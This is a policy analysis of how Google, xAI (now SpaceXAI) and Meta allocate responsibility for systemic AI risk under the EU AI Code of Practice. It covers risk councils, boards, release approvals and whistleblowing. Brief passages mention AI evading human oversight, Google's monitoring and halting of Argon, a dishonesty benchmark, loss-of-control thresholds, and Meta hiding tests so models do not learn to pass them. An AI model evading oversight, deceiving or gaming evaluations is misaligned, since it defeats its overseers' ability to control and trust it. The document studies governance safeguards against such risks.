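Google (2025) also reported that it had certified the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard Anthropic also uses. It also said that an outside evaluation had rated Google Cloud AI "mature" in its readiness to meet such standards. These checks cover products and how Google manages them, so they give little assurance about a decision inside Google DeepMind to accept the risk of a new model.

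Version 3.1 contains almost nothing on resources and risk culture. It has no provisions on staff or computing power for the risk functions, or on employees reporting a breach, whereas Anthropic's policy has detailed rules on reporting. Google may cover these subjects in company-wide internal policies.

### Can a council of employees oversee the risk?

Under the Code's presumption, a council of employees can probably take the place of a board committee only if it is independent of the executives whose decisions it supervises.

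There is a reasonable case for the councils. Their members understand the technology and can study the evidence on each model, while Alphabet's directors supervise a group that also sells advertising, runs data centres and operates self-driving taxis. A director who sees a quarterly summary may be independent but unable to judge whether a test was any good. The councils also have some experience of oversight, since under version 2.0 the AGI Safety Council periodically reviewed how Google implemented the framework. Measure 8.1 allows companies to divide responsibility to suit their structure, and a group as large as Alphabet has more reason than most to use specialised bodies below its board.

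The case against the councils rests on who leads them and what they do. Ibrahim, King and Legg were all senior members of Google DeepMind in March 2026, so the councils would be supervising decisions by their leaders' colleagues, and perhaps by their superiors. The Responsibility and Safety Council also partners with research and product teams on the unit's most important work. This is useful, but a body that helps shape a project is badly placed to judge afterwards whether management handled its risks properly. Version 2.0 also gave bodies of this kind the power to approve response plans, which is part of managing risk rather than supervising how it is managed.

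The councils' position also looks insecure, because Google removed them from its framework without public explanation and could presumably reorganise them just as easily. A board committee is harder to abolish quietly, and its members owe their duties to the company rather than to the head of a research unit.

On balance, the two DeepMind councils fit the monitoring role much better than the oversight role. The Trust & Compliance Council might be a stronger candidate for oversight, because a Google-wide council would be further from the researchers. But outsiders cannot assess its independence without knowing who sits on it and whether it can overrule Google DeepMind.

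The AGI Futures Council comes closest to the board, because some of its members are Alphabet directors, but it fits neither option well. It is not an ordinary board committee, because its members also include Google's senior managers, who are among the people an overseer would have to supervise. Google says the council gives perspectives and recommendations on topics that include safety and security, scientific "moonshots" and spreading the benefits of AGI. Google's description does not include checking whether the company followed its framework for a particular model.

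The clearest solution would be a committee of Alphabet's directors with a written mandate for systemic risk. As a listed company, Alphabet has an audit committee, which could take on the task. A general mandate to review major risks would be a weaker basis, since the presumption depends on whether the company has assigned the committee responsibility for systemic risk specifically. Neither the framework nor the *Progress Report*'s account of Google's governance forums identifies a board committee with that responsibility.

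Instead of using the presumption, Google could tell the AI Office that Alphabet's full board oversees systemic risk with the councils' help. Measure 8.1 permits this in principle, but Google would have to show that the board receives enough information, early enough, to intervene in a release.

### Which company is responsible

Google DeepMind, Google and its parent Alphabet all have a part in these decisions. Google DeepMind builds the models and approves their release, and Google signed the Code. Frontier Risk notes that version 3.1 of the framework consistently refers to "Google", while earlier versions referred to Google DeepMind. The change makes sense legally because the duties fall on the company that places the model on the market, whichever unit built it. Google does not specify in the framework which legal entity that is for the EU.

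Read literally, the Code assigns oversight to the signatory's own management body, which would be the top level of Google and not Alphabet's board. The rule's purpose favors Alphabet's board, because its directors can overrule Google's management. OpenAI followed the literal reading when it gave the board of its Irish subsidiary oversight for EU purposes. For Google, oversight by Alphabet's board seems better, provided that its directors formally accept the role and the AI Office can hold the signatory to that arrangement.

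The framework defines an external deployment as a release to entities outside Google. Under that definition, giving a new model to Waymo, a self-driving company, would count as external and could require a review, even though Alphabet is the parent of both Waymo and Google.

### What Google's model releases reveal

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025, version 2.0 of the framework was in force and still included the three councils. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google did not publish a key safety document until weeks after the release, and that an AI governance expert called it "meager". Naming the councils was evidently not enough to make Google explain its decision on time.

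For Gemini 3, released in November 2025, Google published a report on how it had tested the model against the critical levels and why it had "deemed it safe to deploy". Apollo Research and other outside organisations contributed assessments. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google called its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse highly uncertain because historical data is lacking. When estimates are this uncertain, the outcome depends heavily on who makes the final judgement, but the *Progress Report* attributes the conclusion only to "we".

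Gemini 4 Argon is the more demanding case. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September, and Dragan and Popa (2026) discussed its safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on 13 October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, is 217 pages long, according to Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*. In the report's summary, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Google could not rule out that Argon without safeguards was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological information, and the tracked level for evading human oversight.

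The word "approaching" leaves unclear which requirements of version 3.1 applied to Argon. If the model had only come near the critical levels, Google needed a response plan, which no particular body has to approve. If Google treated the model as having reached them, the governance function had to accept the remaining risk and a safety case before external release. Under version 2.0, before Google removed the councils, a body such as the AGI Safety Council would have had to approve the response plan even in the first case.

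The safety report's sections on misuse are divided by type of risk, with headings for threat models, assessments, outside testing and conclusions. None of the headings concerns who accepted the remaining risk, and the passages Mowshowitz quotes again attribute the findings and safeguards to "we".

Google had to make a difficult decision about early access to Argon. According to Free Press Journal, it started the rollout with trusted cyber defenders, who get the model without its cyber guardrails, as do Google's own teams. For these users, protection depends mainly on Google's choice of whom to trust. Version 3.1 of the framework lets Google skip the full capability assessment for small releases to trusted testers if the governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google did assess Argon, but the exception shows how much power the unnamed governance function has.

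Google also had to assess its own research. One heading in the safety report records "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and another records that some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. Mowshowitz describes this as an assessment of automation within Google DeepMind. The framework lets Google rely on information about its own progress, which is sensible because nobody else has it. But the unit with the most to lose from a finding of rapid acceleration therefore supplies the evidence, so an independent monitor would be especially valuable.

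There is some evidence that Google can stop a model's activity. It monitors Argon's reasoning and actions, and a dedicated team responds to alerts. Free Press Journal reports that Google halts execution when necessary, but does not mention who gives the order. The article also mentions a delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google had been expected to release before Argon, but gives no reason for it. The delay is therefore not evidence that a risk executive or council held back a launch.

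## xAI: responsibility under a signature on one chapter

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted Commitment 8 in full but has published very little about how it allocates responsibility. Its current framework gives risks to "risk owners" without identifying any of them, and does not mention a board. Since signing, xAI has also become part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which makes it harder to tell whose board should oversee the risk.

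### What xAI signed

Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported on 31 July 2025, a day before the Commission announced the first signatories, that xAI would sign the Code's safety and security chapter. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes xAI explaining that one portion of the AI Act and the Code promotes AI safety, but that other parts are "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions are "clearly over-reach".

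Neither objection concerns how a company divides responsibility for risk, and leaving out two chapters does not weaken xAI's promises under the third.

For transparency and copyright, xAI has to find its own evidence of compliance. It could point, for example, to the data disclosure at the end of its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it wrote to comply with a California law. The disclosure lists broad types of training data, such as public internet data and data from users, and gives the amount as trillions to tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), but it does not identify any datasets. The AI Office may well find this too brief for the public summary of training content that the AI Act requires, but that would not affect xAI's position on Commitment 8.

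### The risk owners of August 2025

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated 20 August 2025, less than three weeks after the AI Act's duties for these models began to apply. One section has the title "Responsibility for Risks", but only its first sentence concerns responsibility inside the company. xAI designates risk owners, who are responsible for "proactively mitigating identified risks". It does not give their names or job titles, which risks each of them owns, or whom they report to.

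The rest of the section lists steps that xAI "may" take if it learns of an imminent threat: notifying law enforcement, blocking the accounts involved, temporarily shutting down the system and studying the causes afterwards. The Code would assign these steps to xAI's risk owners, but xAI did not assign them to anyone.

In its late-2025 review of this framework, the Future of Life Institute found no oversight body, no monitoring body and no mention of an audit function. The text of the framework supports all three findings. The word "auditors" appears once, but it refers to outside safety testers whom xAI may give less restricted access to its models. They would examine the models, not the company's risk processes. xAI wrote that it would regularly review whether it followed the framework, but did not specify who would do so.

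The review left out xAI's promise to let employees report breaches of the framework anonymously and to protect them from retaliation, which bears on risk culture. The framework also mentions whistleblower protections for employees who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, though a risk can be serious long before it is imminent. The framework comes closer to the Code's indicator on retaliation than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does.

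The framework was more specific about when xAI could release a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. Fixed limits make it less important who decides, because anyone with the results can see whether the model passed. But xAI also wrote that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified, and the framework does not specify who makes that judgement.

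### What two revisions changed

xAI has replaced the framework twice. The version of 30 December 2025 has a new title and refers to California's frontier AI law. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June 2026, keeps that title but follows the Code much more closely.

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties of the risk owners | Mitigate identified risks | Mitigate risks, watch for critical incidents, carry out periodic audits | Mitigate risks, watch for critical incidents |
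| Oversight body | None | None | Unspecified "internal governance structures" |
| Checks on whether xAI follows the framework | Regular review, no reviewer stated | Regular review, and audits by the risk owners | Legal and compliance reviews |
| Who decides on a release | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Limits for a release | Two numerical limits | The same two | Risk tiers without published figures |
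| Reports by staff | Anonymous, with protection from retaliation | The same | "Employee escalation", with no mention of protection |

xAI assigned audits to someone only in the December version, when it gave them to the risk owners. The same people would then mitigate a risk, monitor it and audit their own work. Unless xAI had other people for monitoring and assurance, it met neither of the presumption's conditions on those roles.

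In June xAI removed the sentence about audits. It may have given the task to someone more independent, or it may have stopped promising audits. The framework now refers to continuing legal and compliance reviews of whether the risk functions follow it, much as OpenAI's does. These reviewers are probably more independent than the risk owners, but xAI does not say who receives their findings. The framework also refers to SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside auditor tests security controls over a period of time.

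The June framework covers the same four main risk areas as the Code and adopts its steps for identifying, analysing and accepting systemic risk. xAI now promises to go ahead with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. This partly answers a criticism in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a release decision. The index used evidence up to 3 June, so it did not consider the new framework.

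However, xAI dropped its two numerical limits at the same time. It describes the final decision as a judgement based on all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were. This is a sensible way to use uncertain tests, but it gives more power to whoever makes the judgement, and xAI still does not identify that person or body.

The governance section is two sentences long. In the first, xAI states that it "maintains internal governance structures and practices designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws". In the second, it mentions the legal and compliance reviews and managing risks over a model's lifecycle. It does not describe the structures in either sentence.

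### From xAI to SpaceXAI

SpaceX acquired X.AI Holdings Corp. on 2 February 2026, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned stock market listing. Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026) quotes Musk as saying in May that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" and become SpaceX's AI products. xAI took the name SpaceXAI on 6 July, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026).

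A new brand does not change who the provider is, and the provider is most likely still xAI LLC, a SpaceX subsidiary that uses the name SpaceXAI. The framework of 30 June, published almost eight weeks after Musk's announcement, still names the company as xAI LLC. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) summarises an earlier version of the stock market filing, in which SpaceX described xAI as a subsidiary and listed the EU's AI Act among its regulatory risks. The European Commission still listed the signatory as "xAI" in September.

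Whether the signature carries over depends on what happens to that subsidiary:

- If the company that signed still exists, its signature stands, because a new owner or brand does not change who made the promise.
- If SpaceX absorbs the company and offers Grok in the EU itself, SpaceX becomes the provider, and the duties in Article 55 apply to it directly. The signature is less certain. A successor normally takes over a company's obligations in a merger, but the Code is a voluntary undertaking, and it is debatable whether that passes on in the same way.

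SpaceX could remove the doubt by sending the Commission its own signature form. If xAI's signature lapsed and SpaceX did not sign, SpaceX would have to prove compliance on systemic risk by other means, as xAI already must on transparency and copyright.

#### Which board oversees the risk

As with Google, the Code read literally gives oversight to the signatory's own management body, in this case xAI LLC's. But an American limited liability company does not need a board, and its owner can run it directly. xAI's framework does not mention a board. If there is none, oversight has to come from SpaceX's board or from an independent body. SpaceX's board is also the better choice, for the same reason that Alphabet's board is for Google.

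The difficulty is that Musk chairs that board and is also SpaceX's chief executive and chief technical officer. Under the share structure in SpaceX's June filing, he can elect a majority of the directors as long as he holds most of the votes of one class of shares, and the remaining directors as long as he holds most of the votes overall. SpaceX expects to be a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and plans to use exemptions from some of the exchange's governance requirements.

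The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected in a letter to SpaceX that these special voting rights have no expiry date. *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) adds that control would presumably pass to Musk's heirs or trustees if he died, and that the prospectus does not disclose who they are.

The same person remained in charge after the merger, which SpaceX accounted for as a transaction between companies under common control. But the merger brought xAI under a board with some independent directors. According to Business Reporter's *IPO-bound SpaceX's board is stacked with Musk empire loyalists*, SpaceX expects Randy Glein to chair its audit committee. Glein, an investor, became an independent director in February 2026 after attending board meetings as an observer for more than 16 years.

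As with Alphabet's audit committee, SpaceX would have to make this committee formally responsible for systemic risk, and xAI and the AI Office would have to accept a committee of the parent company as the overseer. Its members would have to understand AI risk in addition to rockets and satellites. Their independence in practice would be open to question even if they formally met the condition, because they would be supervising a chief executive who can replace them.

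#### Who is left to own the risk

Staff below the board may have changed too, including some of the risk owners that xAI designated in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a letter from SOC Investment Group about staff departures at xAI. The letter cites a March post in which Musk said the company was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". The sentence about designating risk owners hardly changed between August 2025 and June 2026, and it identifies nobody, so outsiders could not tell if a position had become vacant.

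### The five questions

1. **Who holds each responsibility?** The risk owners hold the second one, ownership, at least in part. xAI has not published who holds the other three.
2. **At what level do they sit?** This is unknown. A "risk owner" could be the head of research or an engineer two levels below. Only a senior executive would meet the presumption.
3. **Is monitoring separate from research and products?** Nothing published shows that it is. The risk owners watch for critical incidents themselves, and the legal and compliance reviews are narrower than the monitoring that the Code describes.
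4. **What is public?** xAI publishes a framework of several pages that covers risk assessment in some detail and governance in two sentences. It is unclear whether this is the whole Framework or a summary of what the AI Office receives.
5. **Is there evidence that the allocation worked in a real decision?** xAI's three frameworks do not describe a release that a risk owner delayed or changed.

The best-known failure involving xAI's products, the generation of sexually abusive images, also offers little evidence on the last question. Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery* (2026) reported in April that several authorities around the world were investigating, and that SpaceX had told investors in a filing that it might lose access to some markets. Directors of American companies normally sign such filings, so SpaceX's board almost certainly knows about the problem.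 But the warning concerns the risk to SpaceX's business, and Reuters does not report who at xAI was responsible for preventing the images. The 2025 frameworks concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so xAI may not have assigned this responsibility to any risk owner.

On resources, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. This is partly because xAI was not among the five companies that replied to the institute's survey, which asked about safety teams. However, a company with a large safety team could easily have proved it by replying.

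### What confidentiality can explain

xAI has a reasonable defence for publishing so little. The unredacted Framework, which goes only to the AI Office, could contain a complete chart of roles. xAI may also want to spare its staff public attention, which can be hostile for people who work for Musk. And a list of job titles from early 2026 might have been out of date within months because of the merger.

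These reasons explain missing names better than missing roles. The Code accepts job titles, and OpenAI's public framework includes a section on how responsibility is allocated. The title of a board committee is also unlikely to be a trade secret, since SpaceX's expected committee chairs are already public.

Confidentiality also does not explain why the promises changed. In December, xAI said publicly that risk owners would carry out audits and that employees who report a breach would be protected from retaliation. Six months later, it removed both promises without giving a reason in the new framework. xAI may have moved them to internal policies, but it could withdraw those with less public notice.

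The AI Office itself may not know clearly who oversees systemic risk at xAI. If xAI's last description of how it allocates responsibility dates from before February 2026, it predates SpaceX's ownership, and xAI has to update it if the overseers have changed. xAI may have done so when it revised its public framework in June, but the framework does not mention SpaceX.

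## Meta: showing compliance without signing

Meta is the only one of the five companies that has signed no part of the Code, so it has to show compliance with Article 55 by other means. Since April 2026 it has published more about who decides on its models' risks than Google or xAI, which did sign.

### Why Meta refused

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that Meta would not sign the Code, eight days after the Commission published it. He made the statement on LinkedIn (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025), saying that Europe "is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025). He objected that the Code creates legal uncertainties for model developers and contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also argued that it could slow AI progress in Europe and affect European companies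 (The Decoder, *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*).

Kaplan did not identify particular measures in his complaint about scope, but the complaint could reasonably apply to Commitment 8, because its four roles do not appear in Article 55. Signing is voluntary, however, so the Code cannot by itself widen Meta's legal duties.

Legal uncertainty is a weaker reason for not signing. Some wording in Measure 8.1 is unclear, such as whether an internal council is an "independent body". But outside the Code, Meta has no agreed wording at all and learns whether its arrangement is adequate only when the Commission assesses it. A signatory can also withdraw its signature at any time, according to the European Commission's FAQ on signing.

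Meta does avoid one kind of exposure by not signing. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. The AI Office can therefore hold a signatory that neglects its risk culture to a specific promise that Meta has not made.

In July 2026, Meta announced that it would sign a different EU code, on the transparency of AI-generated content, so it does not refuse EU codes on principle. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, presented this as a continuation of labelling work that Meta had announced in February 2024. Signing that code does not help Meta show compliance with Article 55, but it suggests that the company signs codes that match what it already does.

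### What the Commission expects from a provider outside the Code

The European Commission's FAQ describes three consequences of staying outside:

1. The provider has to report the measures it has implemented to the AI Office.
2. It is expected to explain how those measures ensure compliance with the Act. The Commission's example is a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code.
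3. It may receive more requests for information, and more requests for access to its models so that the AI Office can evaluate them, throughout a model's life.

The Commission says it will make the extra requests because the AI Office will understand less about how such a provider complies. The Office will typically need more detail, including about later modifications to a model. Providing it could be a lot of work for Meta, which released Muse Spark in April 2026 and at least three newer versions of its flagship model by mid-October.

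The FAQ sets no format or deadline for the report or the explanation. A signatory has to confirm its Framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market, whereas Meta could wait to be asked who is responsible for its risks. However, the Commission promises in the FAQ to treat signatories that need time to implement the Code as acting in good faith, and it makes no such promise to other providers.

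The FAQ describes how the Commission intends to proceed and is not law, so declining to write a gap analysis would not in itself be a breach. But according to Mondaq, Article 91 lets the Commission demand any documents and information it needs to check compliance, and it may fine companies for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If it did make such a demand, Meta would have to supply much the same material, probably by a deadline the Commission set.

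### What "adequate" means

The Act allows "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Paraphrasing this as "something equivalent to the Code" is ambiguous, because the equivalence could be in structure, results or function.

If it meant the same structure, Meta would need the same four roles, and the Code would be compulsory in all but name.

If compliance meant achieving the same results, Meta would have to show that its risks are no higher than they would be under the Code. Recital (f) of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, gives this view some support. It credits providers that achieve "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" more efficiently by alternative means. But the worst outcomes are rare, so a company that has not yet caused a disaster may have good governance or may have been lucky.

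Equivalence of function is easier to check, because it asks whether people who are able to do the work actually do it. The argument for applying this test to Meta has five steps:

1. Article 55(1) requires a provider to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level.
2. The article does not prescribe who inside the company does this, and it allows means of compliance other than the Code. A provider can therefore comply without the Code's four roles.
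3. Mitigating a risk can mean delaying, restricting or cancelling a release, which only someone with authority over the release can do.
4. The duty lasts as long as the model does. A provider that cannot identify who holds this authority cannot show that it will meet the duty next month, after staff have left or reorganised.
5. Meta therefore need not copy the four roles, but it must show that someone with authority does the work.

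The first two steps rest on the text of the Act, and the third is hard to deny. The fourth is the easiest to dispute. Meta could reply that its assessments are good and that it is nobody else's business who approved them. That would be a decent answer for a single model with a finished and convincing assessment, but it is much weaker for a model Meta has not built yet or an incident that requires someone to act within hours.

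The argument also supports some of the Code's roles better than others. It clearly requires an owner. It reasonably supports monitoring, since people who want to launch a product are more likely to misjudge its risks, but it does not show that the monitor must be a separate executive. Board oversight and internal audit have the weakest basis in the statute, because a company could in principle manage its risks well without either. To insist on them, the AI Office would have to argue that a company as large as Meta cannot otherwise know whether its process works, which is plausible but depends on facts about Meta that the AI Office would have to establish.

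One objection is that this makes little practical difference, because the AI Office will measure Meta against the Code anyway. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing a provider's own measures with the Code's. It has found the Code adequate and has no other text that covers internal responsibility in this detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has described the safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may help shape expectations worldwide. The Code also defines best practice as what providers of these models accept among themselves, so Meta will find it harder to defend a different arrangement as more companies adopt the Code's roles.

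The objection is probably right about how officials will work. An official who has read several Frameworks that follow Commitment 8 will look for the same roles in Meta's documents. But comparing Meta with the Code only shows where the two differ. The Commission offers the gap analysis as a way to explain compliance, which would make no sense if every gap were a breach. A finding against Meta would have to rest on Article 55.

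Signatories such as OpenAI can also fall outside the presumption in Measure 8.1 without automatically being in breach, and the AI Office could hardly demand more of a company that never signed. In practice, a signatory that meets the presumption has little to explain, while Meta has to justify each gap.

### From a "leadership team" to two job titles

When the AI Act's duties began to apply in August 2025, Meta relied on its Frontier AI Framework. The copy of version 1.1 in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, is dated 3 February 2025, the same date as the original version. Meta's later change log does not list version 1.1, so that version probably differed little from the original.

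According to Meta (2025), under version 1.1 the relevant research or product teams reviewed a model's remaining risk, joined "as needed" by a multidisciplinary group of reviewers. "A leadership team" then asked for more tests, required more safeguards or approved the release. According to a footnote, "senior-level decision-makers" approved the final assessment of how much the model would help an attacker. Meta did not identify the members of the leadership team or the senior-level decision-makers, or say whether they were the same people.

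This text fails the functional test at the fourth step. Someone at Meta had the authority to stop a release, but outsiders could not tell who, and neither could the AI Office unless Meta gave it more information.

Meta replaced the framework on 7 April 2026 and presented the new one the next day, together with its safety report on Muse Spark, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* assigns responsibility to the Chief AI Officer, a post held by Alexandr Wang, and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The Director is an employee who reports to Wang and, despite the title, does not sit on the board. The framework does not name the Director.

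A model now goes through these steps:

1. Meta tests the model, usually without its safeguards, and sometimes with outside experts.
2. The Chief AI Officer and the Director together assign it to one of three risk levels: moderate or lower, high, or critical.
3. Meta adds safeguards and assesses the risk that remains.
4. Research or product teams review that assessment, with other reviewers as needed.
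5. The Chief AI Officer or the Director asks for more information, requires further safeguards or approves the model for deployment.

The framework is inconsistent about who must approve deployment. The passage on deployment decisions allows either officer to approve a model, but the section on accountability requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Under both versions, Wang can approve a release without the Director's consent, even though the Director shares the decision on how dangerous the model is.

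Meta also softened the consequences of each risk level. According to its change log, the instruction for critical-risk models changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the instruction for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The change for high-risk models may be smaller than it looks, because the old framework already called for reducing their risk to moderate. The change for critical-risk models is larger, because development may now continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The two officers are the people most likely to judge whether they are.

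In its evaluation report of 9 July, Meta (2026) wrote that Muse Spark 1.1 reached the high level before safeguards were applied, but stayed at moderate or lower for loss of control. Meta concluded that its safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower in every area, and wrote "we therefore release Muse Spark 1.1". The new process was in force by then, but it is unclear from that sentence whether Wang, the Director or both approved the release.

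The report lists two teams as its authors, the company's AI Security Team and a team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the organisation Wang leads. So at least some of the people who judge the models work in the same organisation as those who build them.

### Measure 8.1, role by role

A gap analysis for Commitment 8 could start from the table below, which compares the 2026 framework with the arrangement presumed sufficient under the Code. That arrangement is the most precise benchmark available, though Meta does not have to match it.

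| Responsibility | What Meta's framework covers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The board oversees "product and regulatory compliance" | A board committee or independent body with responsibility for systemic risk |
| Ownership | The Chief AI Officer oversees the whole evaluation and mitigation process and approves deployment | An executive in charge of serious incidents |
| Support and monitoring | The Director of Alignment and Risk carries out risk assessments and writes the reports; a company-wide risk review checks new launches | A senior executive outside research and products who is responsible for monitoring |
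| Assurance | An "internal governance function" periodically reviews risk management | A named head, a stated recipient for its findings, and outside assurance of the process |

#### Ownership

The Code calls for the owner of a risk to be an executive who runs the work that creates it. Meta's case is strongest on this point, because Wang clearly does. Fortune (2025) reported that he oversees thousands of engineers and scientists. Huang's *Meta Superintelligence Labs*, an organisation chart of more than 60 leaders and researchers, shows nearly 30 of them reporting directly to Wang.

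The framework gives less detail on incidents. Meta describes a global incident response programme that finds incidents and reports critical ones "as appropriate", but does not name an executive responsible for it. Wang may be in charge of the programme, since he oversees the mitigation process, though at a company of Meta's size a security or legal department could equally run it.

#### Support and monitoring

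The Director is better classed as one of the operational managers to whom a risk owner delegates work than as Meta's monitor. The framework makes this person responsible for "executing the lifecycle of risk assessment and mitigation", and putting safeguards in place is part of managing the risk.

Independence is even harder because the Director reports to the head of the lab and so is poorly placed to challenge him, although the Code's presumption does not depend on reporting lines. Wang has to ensure that the Director has enough people, money and computing power. Measure 8.2 also lists access to information, which Meta promises to its governance function but not expressly to the Director.

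Meta's "Lines of Defense" model, which resembles the division of risk work in banks, may include a functional equivalent of the Code's monitoring role. Before every new launch, a mandatory risk review must demonstrate and verify that the risks are sufficiently mitigated. The review would fill the monitoring role if a senior executive outside Wang's organisation runs it. The framework does not specify which team forms which line, and that would be the most useful single fact for Meta to give the AI Office.

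Meta also withholds certain safety tests from the teams that train its models, so that a model does not simply learn to pass them. This makes the results more reliable, but it does not protect the people who interpret them from pressure to launch.

#### Oversight

Meta's board oversees compliance, presumably including compliance with the AI Act. This is narrower than overseeing systemic risk, since a board that hears only whether the company followed its rules may never learn that a decision was close. The framework gives the board no role in approving releases, and the Chief AI Officer and the Director confirm updates to the framework. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, also chairs the board and controls most of the shareholder votes, which limits the board's independence.

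Meta could argue that Article 55 does not require a board committee, and on the reasoning above it might win. It could also easily avoid the argument by giving the task to its audit committee.

#### Assurance

The internal governance function reviews Meta's risk management and, according to the framework, has sufficient access and resources, which is a reasonable start on assurance. But Meta says it provides compliance oversight "for product teams", so it may not also examine the research lab, where Meta trains the models. The framework does not specify whether the board receives its findings. Meta works with outside experts on its evaluations where appropriate, but they test models and do not audit the risk management process.

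#### Raising concerns

When Meta published its framework in April, it was still developing its protocol for reporting breaches. Employees will be able to report confidentially or anonymously, will receive regular updates, and will be explicitly protected from retaliation if they act in good faith. All reports will ultimately go to the governance function, the Director and the Chief AI Officer, so Wang would be among the recipients of a complaint that he approved a release too early. It helps that the governance function would also see the complaint, but Anthropic's policy handles this problem better because it provides a board member to receive reports about the responsible officer.

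#### Risks and models that nobody owns

The framework assigns responsibility only for the risks and models it covers. It has thresholds for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, but lists radiological and nuclear risks only as subjects for further investigation. Its risk areas do not include harmful manipulation, which the Code requires signatories to assess. This omission is notable because Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta handles other harms through separate safety processes, which may well cover manipulation, but it would have to show the AI Office who is responsible.

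The framework may also cover fewer models than the Act. A model counts as "Frontier AI" if Meta trained it with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, or if it is likely to be particularly capable in one of the risk areas. A Meta model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations that was no more dangerous than its predecessors could therefore fall under Article 55 but not the framework. Meta probably took its figure from California's frontier AI law. The definition allows for another threshold as standards evolve, so Meta could adopt the EU figure.

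### Which Meta models the duties cover

This matters in the EU only if Meta has placed a model with systemic risk on the market there, and the answer is different for Llama 4, Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer.

| Model | Covered by the transition rule? | Offered in the EU? | Systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Yes, until 2 August 2027 | Partly: the licence excludes developers based in the EU | Unconfirmed |
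| Muse Spark (April 2026) and later versions | No | Unconfirmed | Likely, on Meta's own claims |
| Muse Glimmer (2026, open weights) | No | Depends on the licence | Doubtful |

Meta released the Llama 4 models before August 2025, so it has until August 2027 to make any of them classed as posing systemic risk comply with the AI Act. Its licence did not grant people or companies based in the EU rights to the multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text. The restriction did not apply to end users of products containing the models, so Llama 4 may still have reached the EU market through those products.

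Muse Spark came out eight months after the duties began to apply, so it gets no extra time to comply. Meta could not easily present it as a new version of Llama 4 either, because the company said it had rebuilt its AI technology from the ground up (Fortune, 2026).

Meta also claimed that the rebuilt system could match Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute". If so, a capability that once took 10^26 operations to train would now take fewer than 10^25, and a model with that capability would no longer be presumed to carry systemic risk. The claim doesn't show that Muse Spark is below the threshold, because it covers only the compute needed to match Maverick, not the total Meta used for Muse Spark.

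Capability provides better evidence, because Meta keeps saying that it has caught up with the leading models. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Wang called Muse Spark 1.3 competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In October Meta claimed that its newest model, Muse Wonder, matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work, but published no benchmarks to support this (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). The claims may be partly marketing, but they would make it hard for Meta to convince the Commission that its models are too weak for the systemic-risk class.

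It is less clear whether Meta offers these models in the EU. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* assessed that model for use in Meta AI, the company's assistant, and developers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's API, but neither fact establishes that customers in the EU have access.

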